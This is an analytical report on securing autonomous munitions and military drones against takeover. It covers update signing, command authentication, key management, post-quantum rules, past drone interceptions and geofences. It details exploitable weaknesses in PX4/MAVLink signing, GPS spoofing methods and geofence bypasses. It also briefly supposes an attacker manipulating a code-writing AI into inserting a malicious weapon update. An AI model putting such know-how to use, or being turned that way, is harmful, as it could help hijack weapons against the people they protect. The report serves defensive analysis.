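Huber and Scott proposed weighing the years of protection against their cost. If a programme spends $50 million on research and development, they argued, paying $10 million for five years of protection is questionable, but ten years for the same price in a larger programme looks much better. They also saw little point in heavily protecting a chip that commercial products would match within three to five years. This approach is sensible for technology that an enemy wants to copy, but it works less well for commandeering, because a key to a fleet of obsolete munitions is dangerous for as long as the munitions are in service.

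Anti-tamper protection works better against an attacker who has little time. A saboteur with 20 minutes alone in a depot cannot practise on 50 munitions. To alter one undetected, the saboteur would have to get past the enclosure without leaving a trace and install software that passes the signature checks. Protection that delays the saboteur by a few hours may therefore be enough.

### A signed but malicious update

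In the second case, the munition stays in its owner's possession, but an attacker has compromised the office that develops its software, perhaps by hacking a developer's computer or manipulating an AI that writes code there. The attacker adds a change that makes the munition classify one type of friendly truck as an enemy vehicle. Nobody notices the change, the owner's signing system signs the update, and soldiers install it on a thousand munitions.

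When one of these munitions powers up, its permanent program finds the first signature valid, and the remaining checks also succeed because the owner signed everything. The enclosure is intact, so the sensors detect nothing and the keys stay in place. The encrypted memory hides the malicious code from anyone trying to read it. If the owner has the munition report which software it is running, the report will match the approved version.

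The munition will attack the wrong trucks even though every layer has worked as designed. Stronger enclosures or better coatings would make no difference, because the attacker never needed to open anything. Keeping the owner's signing key in a security chip would stop a thief from copying it, but would not prevent this attack, because the chip would still sign any update that the authorized system submitted.

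This case is not really within the scope of Directive 5200.47E, which defines anti-tamper to include preventing alteration only when it is "due to reverse engineering". This attacker did not need to reverse-engineer the weapon. *Critical Program Information Identification* (Woods, 2022) puts protection against malicious code in a separate branch of the Pentagon's work, alongside supply-chain security. According to the presentation, the department was updating the directive to clarify its focus on hands-on threats to equipment that may be outside American control. That division of labour is reasonable, but it means a weapon can meet every anti-tamper requirement and still be vulnerable to takeover through its own update system.

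Anti-tamper protection may make it harder to recover from an intruder's update. Once friendly trucks start exploding, the owner will want to examine the suspect munitions, but the encryption and enclosures that hinder an enemy laboratory will also slow a field inspector. The owner will also want to restore the last good version of the software. If a counter blocks older versions, the owner has to sign a new version, and until investigators find the intruder, that means relying on the development office that produced the bad update.

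## Authenticating commands and managing keys

Command authentication, a cryptographic check on each order, protects a weapon against forged radio messages. Enclosures and coatings can't stop these messages because an enemy can send them without touching the weapon. The check is quick and well understood, but managing the keys is much harder.

### How a weapon checks an order

Suppose an operator wants to send the example munition to search a different road. The control station and the munition hold the same secret key, and both keep count of the orders so far. The station gives the new order the next number, 42, and runs the order, the number and the key through a function that produces a short string of bits called a tag:

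tag = MAC(key, order ‖ number)

MAC stands for message authentication code, and the two bars mean that the station joins the order and the number end to end. The station transmits the order, the number and the tag, but never the key.

The munition repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the result differs from the tag it received, the message changed in transit or came from someone without the key, and the munition discards it. If the two match and 42 is higher than the last number it accepted, the munition obeys the order and then refuses any later order numbered 42 or lower. With a sound MAC function, nobody can feasibly work out the tag for a new order without the key, even after recording thousands of valid orders and their tags.

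Numbering orders protects against replay, in which an enemy records a valid order and transmits it again later. The enemy can do this without having the key or understanding the message, because the recorded tag is still correct. Suppose the operator orders an attack on a bridge, then cancels it because a bus is approaching. Without numbering, an enemy could restart the attack by resending the original order. But if the attack was order 42 and the cancellation was order 43, the munition rejects the repeated order 42. The enemy cannot relabel the recording as order 44, because the tag also covers the number.

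Numbering orders does not let a munition detect that one has been delayed. If jamming blocks order 42 and nothing newer gets through, the munition will still accept order 42 if it arrives half an hour later. Adding a timestamp solves this, because the munition can then refuse any order older than a set limit, such as 30 seconds. But the munition then needs a reliable clock, which is a problem if it gets the time from civil GPS, because those signals can be spoofed.

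### Message signing in MAVLink 2

MAVLink is an open protocol through which many small drones exchange messages with their ground stations. Its second version offers optional message signing, which MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies. Despite the name, these "signatures" are shared-key tags:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key ‖ header ‖ payload ‖ CRC ‖ link ID ‖ timestamp)

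SHA-256 is a standard function that condenses any input to 256 bits. The payload is the message's content, and the header includes details such as the sender. The CRC is a checksum that detects transmission errors, and the link ID identifies the channel. The key is 32 bytes long. The tag, timestamp and link ID together add 13 bytes to each message.

The timestamp counts units of ten microseconds since the start of 2015 and must increase with every message on a link, so it also serves as a counter. A receiver discards any signed message that is older than the last one from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock.

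A 48-bit tag has about 281 trillion possible values. A forger making 1,000 random guesses a second would need about 8,900 years on average to find a correct one. Over the example munition's 40-minute flight, the chance of success is about one in 117 million. A lucky guess would get a single message accepted without revealing the key.

Blind guessing against one drone is therefore hopeless. It is more feasible against a large fleet, since a forger who could send 1,000 guesses a second to each of 10,000 drones would wait about 11 months on average for the first success. Attacks on the key are a separate risk that this estimate does not cover. MAVLink lets users generate a key from a phrase they type in, and an attacker can test likely phrases against a recorded message on a fast computer, with no radio link to slow the guessing. A randomly generated key resists this attack.

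Signing messages does not protect a drone from those it accepts without checking. PX4 is an open-source autopilot, the software that flies a drone. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, signing is off by default, and a drone with no key accepts every message even if its owner has switched signing on. Even when signing is on and the drone has a key, PX4 accepts a few types of unsigned message, including collision warnings, because some of the equipment that sends them cannot sign. This is sensible for a civilian drone, where a missed warning could cause a crash, but on a weapon it would let an enemy send false warnings.

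PX4's protection against replayed commands can fail after a drone restarts. The autopilot saves its latest timestamp only when it shuts down properly, and most owners just pull out the battery. The saved timestamp therefore usually dates from the day someone loaded the key, and until the drone learns the correct time, it may accept old recorded commands as new. The key is stored on a removable memory card, so anyone who steals the drone can also get the key.

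The system is also vulnerable while a key is being loaded. *Packet Signing*, from the makers of ArduPilot, another open autopilot, notes that the ground station sends the key to the vehicle in plaintext, so users need a secure link for this step. One version of PX4's page says that the autopilot accepts a new key only over a USB cable. Another says that it accepts a first key over any link but that later changes must be signed with the current key. Under the second rule, a drone without a key accepts the first one anyone sends it.

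MAVLink signing does not encrypt messages, so an eavesdropper can still read them, much as insurgents in Iraq watched unencrypted video from American Predator drones.

### Tags and digital signatures

A digital signature can replace the tag. The station signs the order and its number, and the munition needs only the public key to check them. The station can then send one signed order to 50 munitions, none of which holds a key that could forge another order.

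Signatures also help investigators. Both ends of a shared-key link can compute valid tags, so after a bad strike investigators cannot tell from a log of tags whether an order came from the station or from someone who had extracted the munition's key. A signature narrows the source to whoever had access to the private key.

Signatures require more computing and radio time. Under NIST's standard, a signature from ML-DSA-87, a newer algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, is 4,627 bytes, about 350 times the length of MAVLink's addition. A link that carries 50,000 bits a second would need about three quarters of a second to send it. That delay hardly matters for an order to attack, but it rules out signing a stream of steering corrections.

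Most secure links therefore use both methods. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026), a presentation by the official who leads the National Security Agency's work on quantum resistance, outlines the usual sequence. The two ends prove their identities with signatures, agree on a fresh shared secret, and then use fast secret-key methods. If the example munition did this at launch, its shared key would be valid only for that flight.

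### The life of a key

Key management means making, distributing, loading, replacing and destroying keys. Keys have to be random, because an enemy who can predict how the owner makes them can make the same ones. The owner then loads the key into the weapon, usually over a cable or from a handheld device. Anyone who handles that device, or the computer that filled it, could copy the keys before the weapon leaves the depot.

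Keys also need replacing. Doing this by hand is slow, so military radios can receive new keys over the air. Each munition holds a second key used only to protect new keys in transit. If an enemy has extracted this second key as well, they can decrypt the replacement key in the owner's next transmission. The owner can exclude a lost munition only if every munition has its own protecting key, which requires sending thousands of separate messages instead of one broadcast.

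Some munitions will miss a key change because they are switched off in a warehouse or because the enemy is jamming them. If the fleet keeps accepting the old key for a month so that these can catch up, an enemy who has that key can use it for the month. If the fleet drops the old key at once, the owner cannot command the munitions that missed the change. In a war, the owner will be tempted to keep accepting the old key. The Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) tells planners to avoid longer key lifespans and new places on the network with access to keys. A forward post that can rekey munitions by radio is one such place.

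Revoking a key means telling every device that accepts it to reject it before it expires. If the owner loses a munition, the control stations must reject reports authenticated with its key, which is fairly easy because there are few stations and they are usually connected. Revocation is harder when the enemy captures a control station, because every munition must reject that station's commands, including munitions flying in radio silence that cannot receive the warning. Keys that expire after a few hours limit the damage, but the owner must constantly issue new ones and rely on each munition's clock.

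Owners often cannot tell whether they have lost a key. Loitering munitions do not normally come back, so an operator who loses contact with one cannot be sure whether it exploded, sank in a river or landed intact behind enemy lines. If 2% land intact, an army that fires 10,000 will leave about 200 for the enemy to find. The safe rule is to assume the enemy has every munition that nobody saw explode, but no army could follow it if each suspected loss meant rekeying the whole fleet.

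An allied unit may need to redirect munitions that another army has launched. The owner could give the ally the fleet's key, but would then depend on the ally's security as much as on its own and could not take the key back. It could instead issue a separate key that works only for, say, 20 particular munitions until midnight. Or it could keep all the keys and relay the ally's requests through its own station, which is safer but slower and fails if the connection between the two armies does. A common standard makes each option easier, though the armies still have to decide who gets which keys. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order, directs the secretary of state to encourage important countries to adopt algorithms that NIST has standardized.

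### One key or ten thousand

Suppose an army owns 10,000 of the example munitions and an enemy laboratory extracts everything from one of them. The consequences depend on how the army assigned the keys.

| Arrangement | Orders the enemy can forge | What the owner has to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret key for all 10,000 | Orders to the other 9,999 | Replace the key in every munition | One capture endangers the fleet |
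| A different secret key in each | None to other munitions | Stop trusting one key | The owner has to store and protect 10,000 keys |
| The owner's public key in all, plus a key in each for its own reports | None to other munitions | Stop trusting one key | Longer messages, and theft of the owner's private key endangers the fleet |

If 10,000 munitions share one key and an enemy extracts it from a captured munition, the enemy can forge orders to each of the others until that munition is rekeyed. If rekeying one munition by cable takes 15 minutes, 20 technicians working eight hours a day would need about 16 days to rekey the other 9,999. With separate keys, the enemy can only give orders to the munition it already has and send false reports in that munition's name until the owner notices.

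A single key for the whole fleet is convenient because soldiers can load it into every munition in a depot, any station can command any munition, and one message can reach a whole swarm. Separate keys remove much of that convenience, and the control stations need access to the list of all 10,000 keys. A thief who copies that list has the same power as one who extracts the fleet's single key. Separate keys are still much better, because the owner can guard a few command posts far more effectively than thousands of munitions sent into enemy territory. An army can also compromise by giving each swarm of 50 munitions its own key for one mission.

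### What the United States requires

American law classifies weapon systems as national security systems, according to Stern, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets their cryptographic rules. The Department of War's strategy divides their equipment into two categories, high-assurance and commercial. The NSA must certify every high-assurance device, and these devices depend on the agency's infrastructure for keys. In return, the NSA assumes the risk as long as units follow the device's security doctrine. Commercial equipment relies on public algorithms and standard validation. A $20,000 munition built from commercial parts would probably fall into the commercial category.

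The NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) lists the public algorithms that these systems will have to use:

| Purpose | Algorithm | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data | AES with 256-bit keys | Nothing, since it already resists quantum computers |
| Agreeing on a shared key | ML-KEM-1024 | Replaces methods that a quantum computer could break |
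| Signing anything, including firmware | ML-DSA-87 | Replaces methods that a quantum computer could break |
| Signing software and firmware only | LMS or XMSS | Replaces methods that a quantum computer could break |
| Condensing data, for example before signing | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | Very little |

The NSA bars commercial products that use unlisted algorithms from protecting national security systems, unless it has given specific written guidance otherwise. MAVLink's signing would not qualify because it uses SHA-256, which is unlisted.

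New acquisitions must comply from January 1, 2027, unless the NSA specifies otherwise. Equipment that cannot support the new algorithms must be phased out by the end of 2030, and using the algorithms becomes mandatory at the end of 2031. The June executive order sets similar deadlines for the government's other important systems but excludes national security systems. The White House requires the NSA to report to the president each year on the progress of national security systems, with the first report due by December 19, 2026.

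### Preparing for quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most of today's digital signatures and key exchanges rely on. Nobody has publicly shown such a computer, and the NSA wrote in 2024 that experts disagree significantly about when one will exist. Secret-key methods with long keys would remain secure, so a munition that checks each command's authentication tag with a long random key would still reject forged commands, as long as the owner had delivered the key safely.

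The munition's software is more exposed. The Department of War warns that an adversary with a quantum computer could forge the signatures on firmware updates and install malicious software on weapons, perhaps without being detected. It also lists the risk of adversaries gaining control of American systems and turning them against the department.

The NSA considers firmware signatures the most urgent part of the transition because the program that checks them is often impossible to update. If the permanent program in the example munition's chip recognises only elliptic-curve signatures, it will do so for the munition's entire life. The NSA said in December that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). The Pentagon is looking for cheaper solutions for equipment it already has. In September it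 asked for post-quantum encryption that works without replacing or modifying radios and cryptographic cards (Jamison, 2026, *DOW Seeks Input on Software-Based Post-Quantum Encryption*).

Encryption and authentication have different deadlines for becoming resistant to quantum computers. An enemy can record encrypted traffic today and read it once it has a quantum computer, so each year of delay in replacing the encryption exposes more secrets. Old orders won't help the enemy take over a munition that has already been used. It can't forge new orders until it has a quantum computer, but it could then forge them for any system that still accepts the old signatures. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page (October 2026) calls the two threats "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later" and "Trust Now, Forge Later".

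Stern showed why a partial transition to new algorithms helps encryption but barely helps authentication. If 99% of the devices on a network have moved to the new algorithms, about 98% of the conversations between pairs of devices are secure, because both ends have moved. But an attacker can still forge the identities of the remaining 1%, and from there pose as any other device. If an army has updated 99 of its 100 control stations, its munitions still have to accept the old kind of signature from the last one, so they will also accept a forgery of it until the army cancels the old credentials.

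In 2024 the NSA considered long secret keys loaded in advance a better stopgap than new quantum-resistant algorithms that had not been validated. The Department of War now rejects such keys as a quantum-resistant solution outside high-assurance equipment and wants such solutions removed by the end of 2030, with an exemption for some uses that predate 2010. The rule is hard on makers of cheap munitions, for which a preloaded key is the simplest design, but it would discourage operators from running fleets for years without replacing the keys.

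*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that, in the week of the NSA's December advisory, the AI company Anthropic disclosed results that weaken the mathematics behind both new algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic described no practical break but was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. The NSA and two other government bodies said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but still urged industry to upgrade quickly.

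A weakness that develops slowly can still matter for a weapon that will sit in storage for 20 years. LMS and XMSS depend on different mathematics, so they look safer for a program that nobody can change later. Designers could also require two signatures on every order, one from an older algorithm and one from a newer one, so that a forger has to break both. In 2024 the NSA decided against requiring such hybrids, arguing that security products fail more often because they are built or configured wrongly than because an algorithm is broken, and that extra complexity invites errors. That argument still holds for most equipment, but Anthropic's results make it less convincing for long-lived weapons.

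Otto reported that the advisory emphasizes the ability to replace algorithms as much as their strength. A munition that can accept new cryptography through a software update is easier to keep secure, but whoever controls the update system can also replace the program that checks the munition's orders.

### What a valid order leaves open

A fresh order with a correct tag proves that someone or something used the key to produce it. If the example munition receives such an order to attack a convoy, the bits are the same whether an operator typed it on a commander's instructions, an operator typed it at gunpoint, an intruder took over the control station, or an AI with access to the keys composed it. No improvement in the algorithm can help the munition distinguish these cases, because the tag is computed without any information about what anyone intended.

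Designers can make unauthorized orders harder to produce by limiting each key to certain commands, so that a key for recalling munitions cannot authorize an attack. They can also make the munition require two valid tags, made with keys held by two different officers. An intruder then has to compromise both officers' equipment. But if both officers approve whatever the same planning program displays, the intruder only needs to corrupt that program.

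A device that holds the signing key can refuse to sign an order until someone presses a button on it. The press shows that a person was there, but not that they knew what they were approving, because the order on the screen may differ from the one the device signs. A coded release for the firing circuit has the same limitation if a compromised computer can request the code.

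## Recorded interceptions and seizures of military drones

Only a few attacks on the communication links and navigation of military drones are publicly known, and the two best-known incidents happened more than a decade ago. In one, militants in Iraq watched video from American drones. In the other, Iran obtained an American drone almost intact, and the two governments disagreed about how it did so.

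### Predator video in Iraq

In late 2008, American soldiers in Iraq captured a Shiite militant and found video from Predator drones on his laptop. The Predator was a remotely piloted aircraft that could carry Hellfire missiles. Soldiers found more recordings on other laptops in July 2009, and *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009), a Wall Street Journal article, made the story public that December. The militants had used a $26 program made to pick up other people's satellite downloads. Officials suspected Iranian help, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* pointed out that the militants would not have needed it, because people in Baghdad already used the program to watch European football without paying.

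The video could show militants which roads and buildings American forces were watching, but it is uncertain how much this helped them. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there was no indication that the interceptions had compromised operations, according to Defense One's *Encryption of Predator video feeds will take time* (2009). *Predator Intercepts No Big Deal* (2009) quotes Lieutenant General David Deptula, who oversaw the Air Force's drones, as arguing that a viewer who did not know the context would learn little. But an anonymous Air Force officer told Air Force Times that one militia sometimes seemed to have "better early warning" of American raids, according to Big Think. This is weak evidence, since lookouts and informants can also warn a militia, but senior officers had a reason to play the problem down.

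Watching the video gave the militants no control over the aircraft. A Predator sent its video on one channel and received its pilot's commands on another. Anyone in range could pick up the video without transmitting anything. To steer the aircraft, the militants would have had to transmit commands that it accepted, and the military had always encrypted the command channel, according to *Intercepting Predator Video*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Encryption alone does not prove who sent a command, but without the key the militants could hardly have composed a valid one. Officials told the Journal they had no evidence of any interference with the drones' flights. Other drones may have had less protection, since Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, described a need for small, low-power equipment that could encrypt both video and control links on existing vehicles.

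Members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had discussed another risk of the open video link in 2004 and 2005. Officers who knew of the talks told the Journal that the main concern was that an enemy would alter the video before it reached commanders in the field. A misled commander might then order a strike on the wrong target, and the order would carry valid codes. Senior members of the Joint Staff dismissed the concern.

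The American government had known about the unencrypted link since the Bosnian war of the 1990s, but the Pentagon assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, suggested further reasons for the lack of encryption in Columbia University's *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009). Video encryption equipment was uncommon when the Predator was new, around 1995, and might have added a lot of weight and cost. By the time interception became cheap, the military owned many ground stations built for unencrypted video.

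Key management was probably the hardest part of encrypting the video. The Predator's pilots sat at American bases, where keys are easy to guard, but troops of several nationalities watched the video on portable terminals in the field. A single shared key would have been as risky as it is for a fleet of munitions, and with separate keys, a soldier under fire might not have received the right one. Schneier concluded that leaving the video unencrypted was almost certainly the right decision, although he acknowledged that he lacked the information for a full analysis. Bellovin described the choice as one between lives lost through key management flaws and lives lost through interception. Schneier's argument was stronger in 1995 than in 2009, because interception is likely to lead to more deaths once anyone with $26 can watch the video.

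On the day the story appeared, an anonymous defense official said that the military had already dealt with the problem, according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). But in a plan from that July, the Air Force did not expect to finish encrypting the fleet until 2014. Gorman and colleagues explained that the military had to upgrade much of the network connecting the drones to their operators, as well as the equipment on the drones. In April 2011, the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board still thought that operations might require unencrypted broadcasts to troops without security clearances, according to UAS Vision, a drone news site.

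Budget documents are the best evidence of when the fix arrived. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013) put the cost of developing an encrypted line-of-sight link for the Predator at about $10.2 million, roughly the price of two and a half of the aircraft. The 2014 edition recorded that developers had completed the link in fiscal year 2013, more than four years after soldiers found the first laptop and nearly two decades after Bosnia. Fitting the link to every Predator may have taken longer.

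### The RQ-170 in Iran

In December 2011 Iran displayed a captured RQ-170, a stealthy American surveillance drone, on state television. The CIA had lost the drone over north-eastern Iran, and nobody disputes that Iran had it. It looked almost intact, though its left wing was dented and banners hid its undercarriage.

An unnamed Iranian engineer gave the most detailed account of the capture in the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's link to its operators, which forced it onto autopilot, and then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran as though it were at its base in Afghanistan. By this account, they did not have to break into the command channel. The engineer said the drone's underside was damaged because the landing site's altitude differed from the base's by a few metres. American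 officials blamed a malfunction but could not explain how Iran had acquired the drone intact.

The main technical objection to Iran's story is that the drone should have been navigating by encrypted military GPS signals. Shepard and colleagues, the University of Texas researchers who ran the 2012 spoofing test, wrote that these signals would be incredibly difficult to imitate. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed the military signals and imitated the civil ones, but this would have worked only if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civil GPS. Others familiar with GPS considered the technique possible but would not bet on it, according to *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (Owano, 2011). Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the Monitor that even combat-grade GPS was very susceptible to manipulation.

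The landing is the hardest part of Iran's story to believe. The Texas team found that steering a drone with false signals requires continuously knowing its true position. Iran would have had to track a stealth aircraft to the ground, closely enough to correct its descent. The damage is consistent with the engineer's explanation, but also with a rough landing after a malfunction.

Both governments had reasons to prefer their own version, since Iran could claim a victory and the United States could avoid admitting a known weakness. Eight months before the loss, the Air Force's advisory board had warned that jamming or rebroadcasting satellite signals could disrupt drones' navigation. The warning makes Iran's account more plausible but does not prove it.

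Iran certainly gained the drone's airframe and a chance to study it. Iranian lawmakers soon claimed to be close to breaking the aircraft's "secret code", a claim outsiders cannot check. It is not public whether the drone could erase its cryptographic keys (zeroization) or, if it could, whether the erasure worked.

In 2014 Iran unveiled what it called a copy of the captured RQ-170. In February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had entered Israeli airspace from Syria. Israeli officers described it as a copy of the RQ-170, and the Israeli military later said that it had carried explosives. If both claims are right, Iran had turned a captured surveillance design into a weapon and sent it against an American ally. It could have done this by copying the airframe, without reading any of the original's software or keys.

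### The University of Texas demonstration

Iran's claim was one motive for the Texas spoofing test, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012). The researchers owned the drone they attacked and published their methods, so the test is much better documented than the loss of the RQ-170. The University of Texas at Austin's announcement, *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, called the test the first known unequivocal demonstration that GPS spoofing can commandeer a drone.

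The Department of Homeland Security had invited the team to run the test. Their target was a small helicopter drone similar to those police use. It was unmodified, weighed about 4.5 kg and, according to Scientific American, cost $80,000. It hovered on autopilot about 18 metres above the ground, with a safety pilot ready to intervene.

The drone navigated using GPS, an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors. Its software ignored the height that GPS reported and used the altimeter's reading instead. But it still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the drone's next height, and then corrected the prediction with the altimeter. When false GPS signals indicated that the drone was climbing, its estimated height rose and the autopilot made the drone descend to compensate. The altimeter was working properly, but the software gave it too little weight to cancel the error. A second sensor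 protects a drone only if the software can use it to detect that the first is wrong.

The conditions favoured the attackers because the drone was unprotected and stationary, and they knew exactly where it was. They estimated that more than 100 university researchers around the world could build similar equipment from scratch in a year, but that the average hacker could not. They also warned that much simpler commercial equipment could confuse a drone's navigation, though it could not take control of the drone as smoothly.

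The result does not carry over directly to military GPS, because the pattern of the military signals depends on a secret key, and a forger without the key cannot produce it. Encryption therefore provides much of the authentication, since the expected pattern shows that a signal originally came from a satellite. But a repeater that rebroadcasts genuine signals late can still make a receiver calculate the wrong position, much as an enemy can replay a recorded order.

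Shepard and colleagues recommended adding digital signatures to civil signals too. The schemes discussed in 2012 would have checked each satellite's signal every five minutes, and the example munition flies more than 8 km in that time.

### Captures and claims from Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine study each other's drones, but most public accounts of captures come from the side that captured the drone. Three reports from 2026 describe access to video, to an airframe and to software. All three come from Russian state media, which have reason to exaggerate.

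The first resembles the Predator case. Russian war correspondent Aleksandr Sladkov said he had been beside a soldier who could see through the camera of an approaching Ukrainian drone, like an "invisible virtual passenger". He added that Russian forces were already introducing the technique widely. *Russian Soldier Got into a Ukrainian Drone's System in Real Time* (Telyashev, 2026) presented this as breaking through the drone's protection, but Sladkov described watching its video and did not mention steering it.

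RT's *Fighter Tikhy of the "Wolves" Brigade Captured a Heavy Ukrainian Vampire Drone* (2026) reports that in June a Russian soldier seized a Ukrainian Vampire heavy drone after a flat battery forced it to land. The capture required no electronic attack, so only anti-tamper protection could have limited the data recoverable from the drone's memory.

In December, Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer at a Russian drone developer, claimed that his engineers had broken into the software of a Ukrainian strike drone called the Hornet, which is unrelated to the Texas researchers' drone. *Russian Engineers Hacked the Brain of the Ukrainian "Hornet" Drone* (Mironov, 2026) reports that they used neural-network algorithms to break in and then ran the software in a simulator, where it flew missions and destroyed imaginary targets until the engineers understood how it worked. Kuzyakin said that this gave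 them access to communication protocols and data libraries that the Ukrainian army had used.

If Kuzyakin's account is accurate, a laboratory that studies captured weapons is less limited by the number of munitions it has to practise on. Once engineers have the software running in a simulator, they can search it for flaws as often as they like without risking another munition. They still have to extract the software, and Kuzyakin's account does not show how well the Ukrainians had protected it.

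Ukraine does similar work. Matiushenko's *What a Russian Drone Sees* describes a hidden workshop where specialists examine the construction, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones almost continuously. Their findings may help electronic warfare units forge commands that a drone will accept. Secret's unit made Russian drones crash by sending a false reconnection command, and none of the other Ukrainian cases described here comes closer to a takeover by radio.

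One response has been to stop using radio. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Because these drones have no radio link, an enemy cannot jam their signal, intercept their video or send them forged orders over the air. The cable does not protect a drone that lands intact, or one whose control station an enemy has compromised.

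### What the record can support

The table covers the cases above. "Russian claim" marks those that rest on Russian state media.

| Case | What the other side gained | Safeguard that was missing or failed | Turned on its owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator video, Iraq, discovered 2008 | Data: live video and the places under surveillance | Encryption of the video link | No |
| RQ-170, Iran, 2011 | The airframe and some technology; command of its flight only if Iran's account is true | Disputed: protection against false navigation signals, or none if it malfunctioned | No, but Iran built copies |
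| Texas demonstration, 2012 | Brief command of the drone's flight | Authentication of civil GPS | No; a test on the researchers' own drone |
| Russian drones sent a false reconnection command, Ukraine | Enough command to make them crash | Command authentication | No |
| Ukrainian drone's camera, 2026 (Russian claim) | Data: live video | Probably encryption of the video link | Not reported |
| Ukrainian Vampire, 2026 (Russian claim) | The airframe | None against capture; its battery ran out | Not reported |
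| Ukrainian Hornet, 2026 (Russian claim) | Technology and data | Anti-tamper protection, if it had any | Not reported |

None of these accounts describes anyone using a captured or hijacked drone to attack its owner, but there are too few cases to show that such attacks are rare. The RQ-170 and the Texas drone carried no weapons, so an attack was possible in at most five cases. Even if one in three such incidents led to an attack on the owner, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing none in five.

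The recorded cases are also far from a random sample. Armies have reason to hide their losses, and captors have reason to publicise their successes unless publicity would prompt the enemy to fix a weakness the captors are still using. A successful hijacking might also go unrecognised, because if a hijacked drone struck its own side and exploded, investigators might blame a malfunction or an operator's mistake.

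The recorded cases show what can go wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. The Predator case shows that a military can leave a known weakness in place for many years when fixing it is expensive and makes the equipment harder to use. This conclusion is fairly secure because it rests largely on statements by American officials and the Air Force's own budget documents.

The cases provide much less evidence about autonomous weapons. A Predator needed a pilot, so the difficulty of flying a stolen one does not show how hard it would be to use a stolen munition that flies itself.

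## Limits on where and how long a weapon can act

If command authentication and anti-tamper protection fail, limits on place and time still restrict what the new controller can do. A geofence could keep the example munition from flying or attacking outside a set area. Its battery runs out after 40 minutes regardless of what the software does. Its orders could also include a permission that expires after a few minutes unless someone renews it.

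| Limit | What enforces it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Software | A true position, the right map and unaltered firmware |
| Endurance | Physics | Nobody adding energy |
| Expiring permission | Software and a clock | A correct clock, unaltered firmware and control over who can renew |

### How a geofence works

Geofencing software keeps comparing a vehicle's estimated position with a stored boundary and starts a programmed response when the vehicle gets too close. The best-known geofences are those of the Chinese company DJI, one of the biggest drone makers. A DJI drone could not take off inside a no-fly zone, and one that reached the edge from outside slowed down and hovered, according to Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*.

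If the example munition has fixed wings, it cannot hover, so it has to turn before it reaches the boundary. At 100 km/h and a bank of 30 degrees, its turning radius is about 136 metres. If the software checks the position once a second, the munition may fly another 28 metres between checks, and the measured position may be off by 10 metres. The turn therefore has to start about 175 metres inside the boundary, or earlier if the wind is blowing outwards.

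DJI's zones were areas that drones had to keep out of, so a drone without the list of zones could fly anywhere. A weapon is safer with a permitted area to stay inside, because a munition with no map of that area can't attack anything.

Designers also have to decide what the munition does when it can't confirm its position. If it stops attacking whenever it loses GPS, an enemy can disable it with a jammer. If it continues on motion sensors alone, its position estimate drifts. With an error that grows by 2% of the distance flown, the munition could be 600 metres outside its area after 30 km while its software still calculates that it is inside. False navigation signals can cause the same error much faster. A second source of position that does not rely on radio would help, such as a camera system that compares the ground with stored images. Russia's airborne forces are adding optical navigation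 to their Chernika-2 drone, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update* (2025).

Knowing its exact position will not keep a weapon inside its boundary if someone has replaced the firmware that compares the two. Secure boot and signed firmware protect against this, and the map that defines the boundary must be signed too. Firmware rarely changes, but the map changes with every mission, so the planning system must be able to get new maps signed every day. An attacker who compromised that system could draw the permitted area around the wrong target and get the map signed.

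### The record of DJI's no-fly zones

DJI introduced its geofences in 2013 as a voluntary safety feature, and they remained voluntary in the United States. After drones flew close to aircraft at New York's Kennedy airport in 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in the country, but the bill stalled (Leswing, 2015).

By 2017 hobbyists were paying hundreds of dollars for modifications that removed the limits, according to Vice's *Drone Pilots Are Buying Russian Software*. Some objected on principle to a manufacturer restricting property they had paid for, while others objected for practical reasons. One seller's spokesperson said the business grew out of an aerial video company whose drones DJI's zones had blocked even where local authorities had authorized the flights. DJI called its safety systems "advisory" and said they were meant for "the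 average responsible person".

The owners succeeded for much the same reasons that an enemy laboratory might succeed with a captured munition. They had the drone and as much time as they liked, and once one person had found a weakness, thousands could use it. DJI released new firmware in response to reports of unauthorized changes, and later used app updates to counter modified apps that overrode its geofences or height limits. After each fix, owners looked for another weakness.

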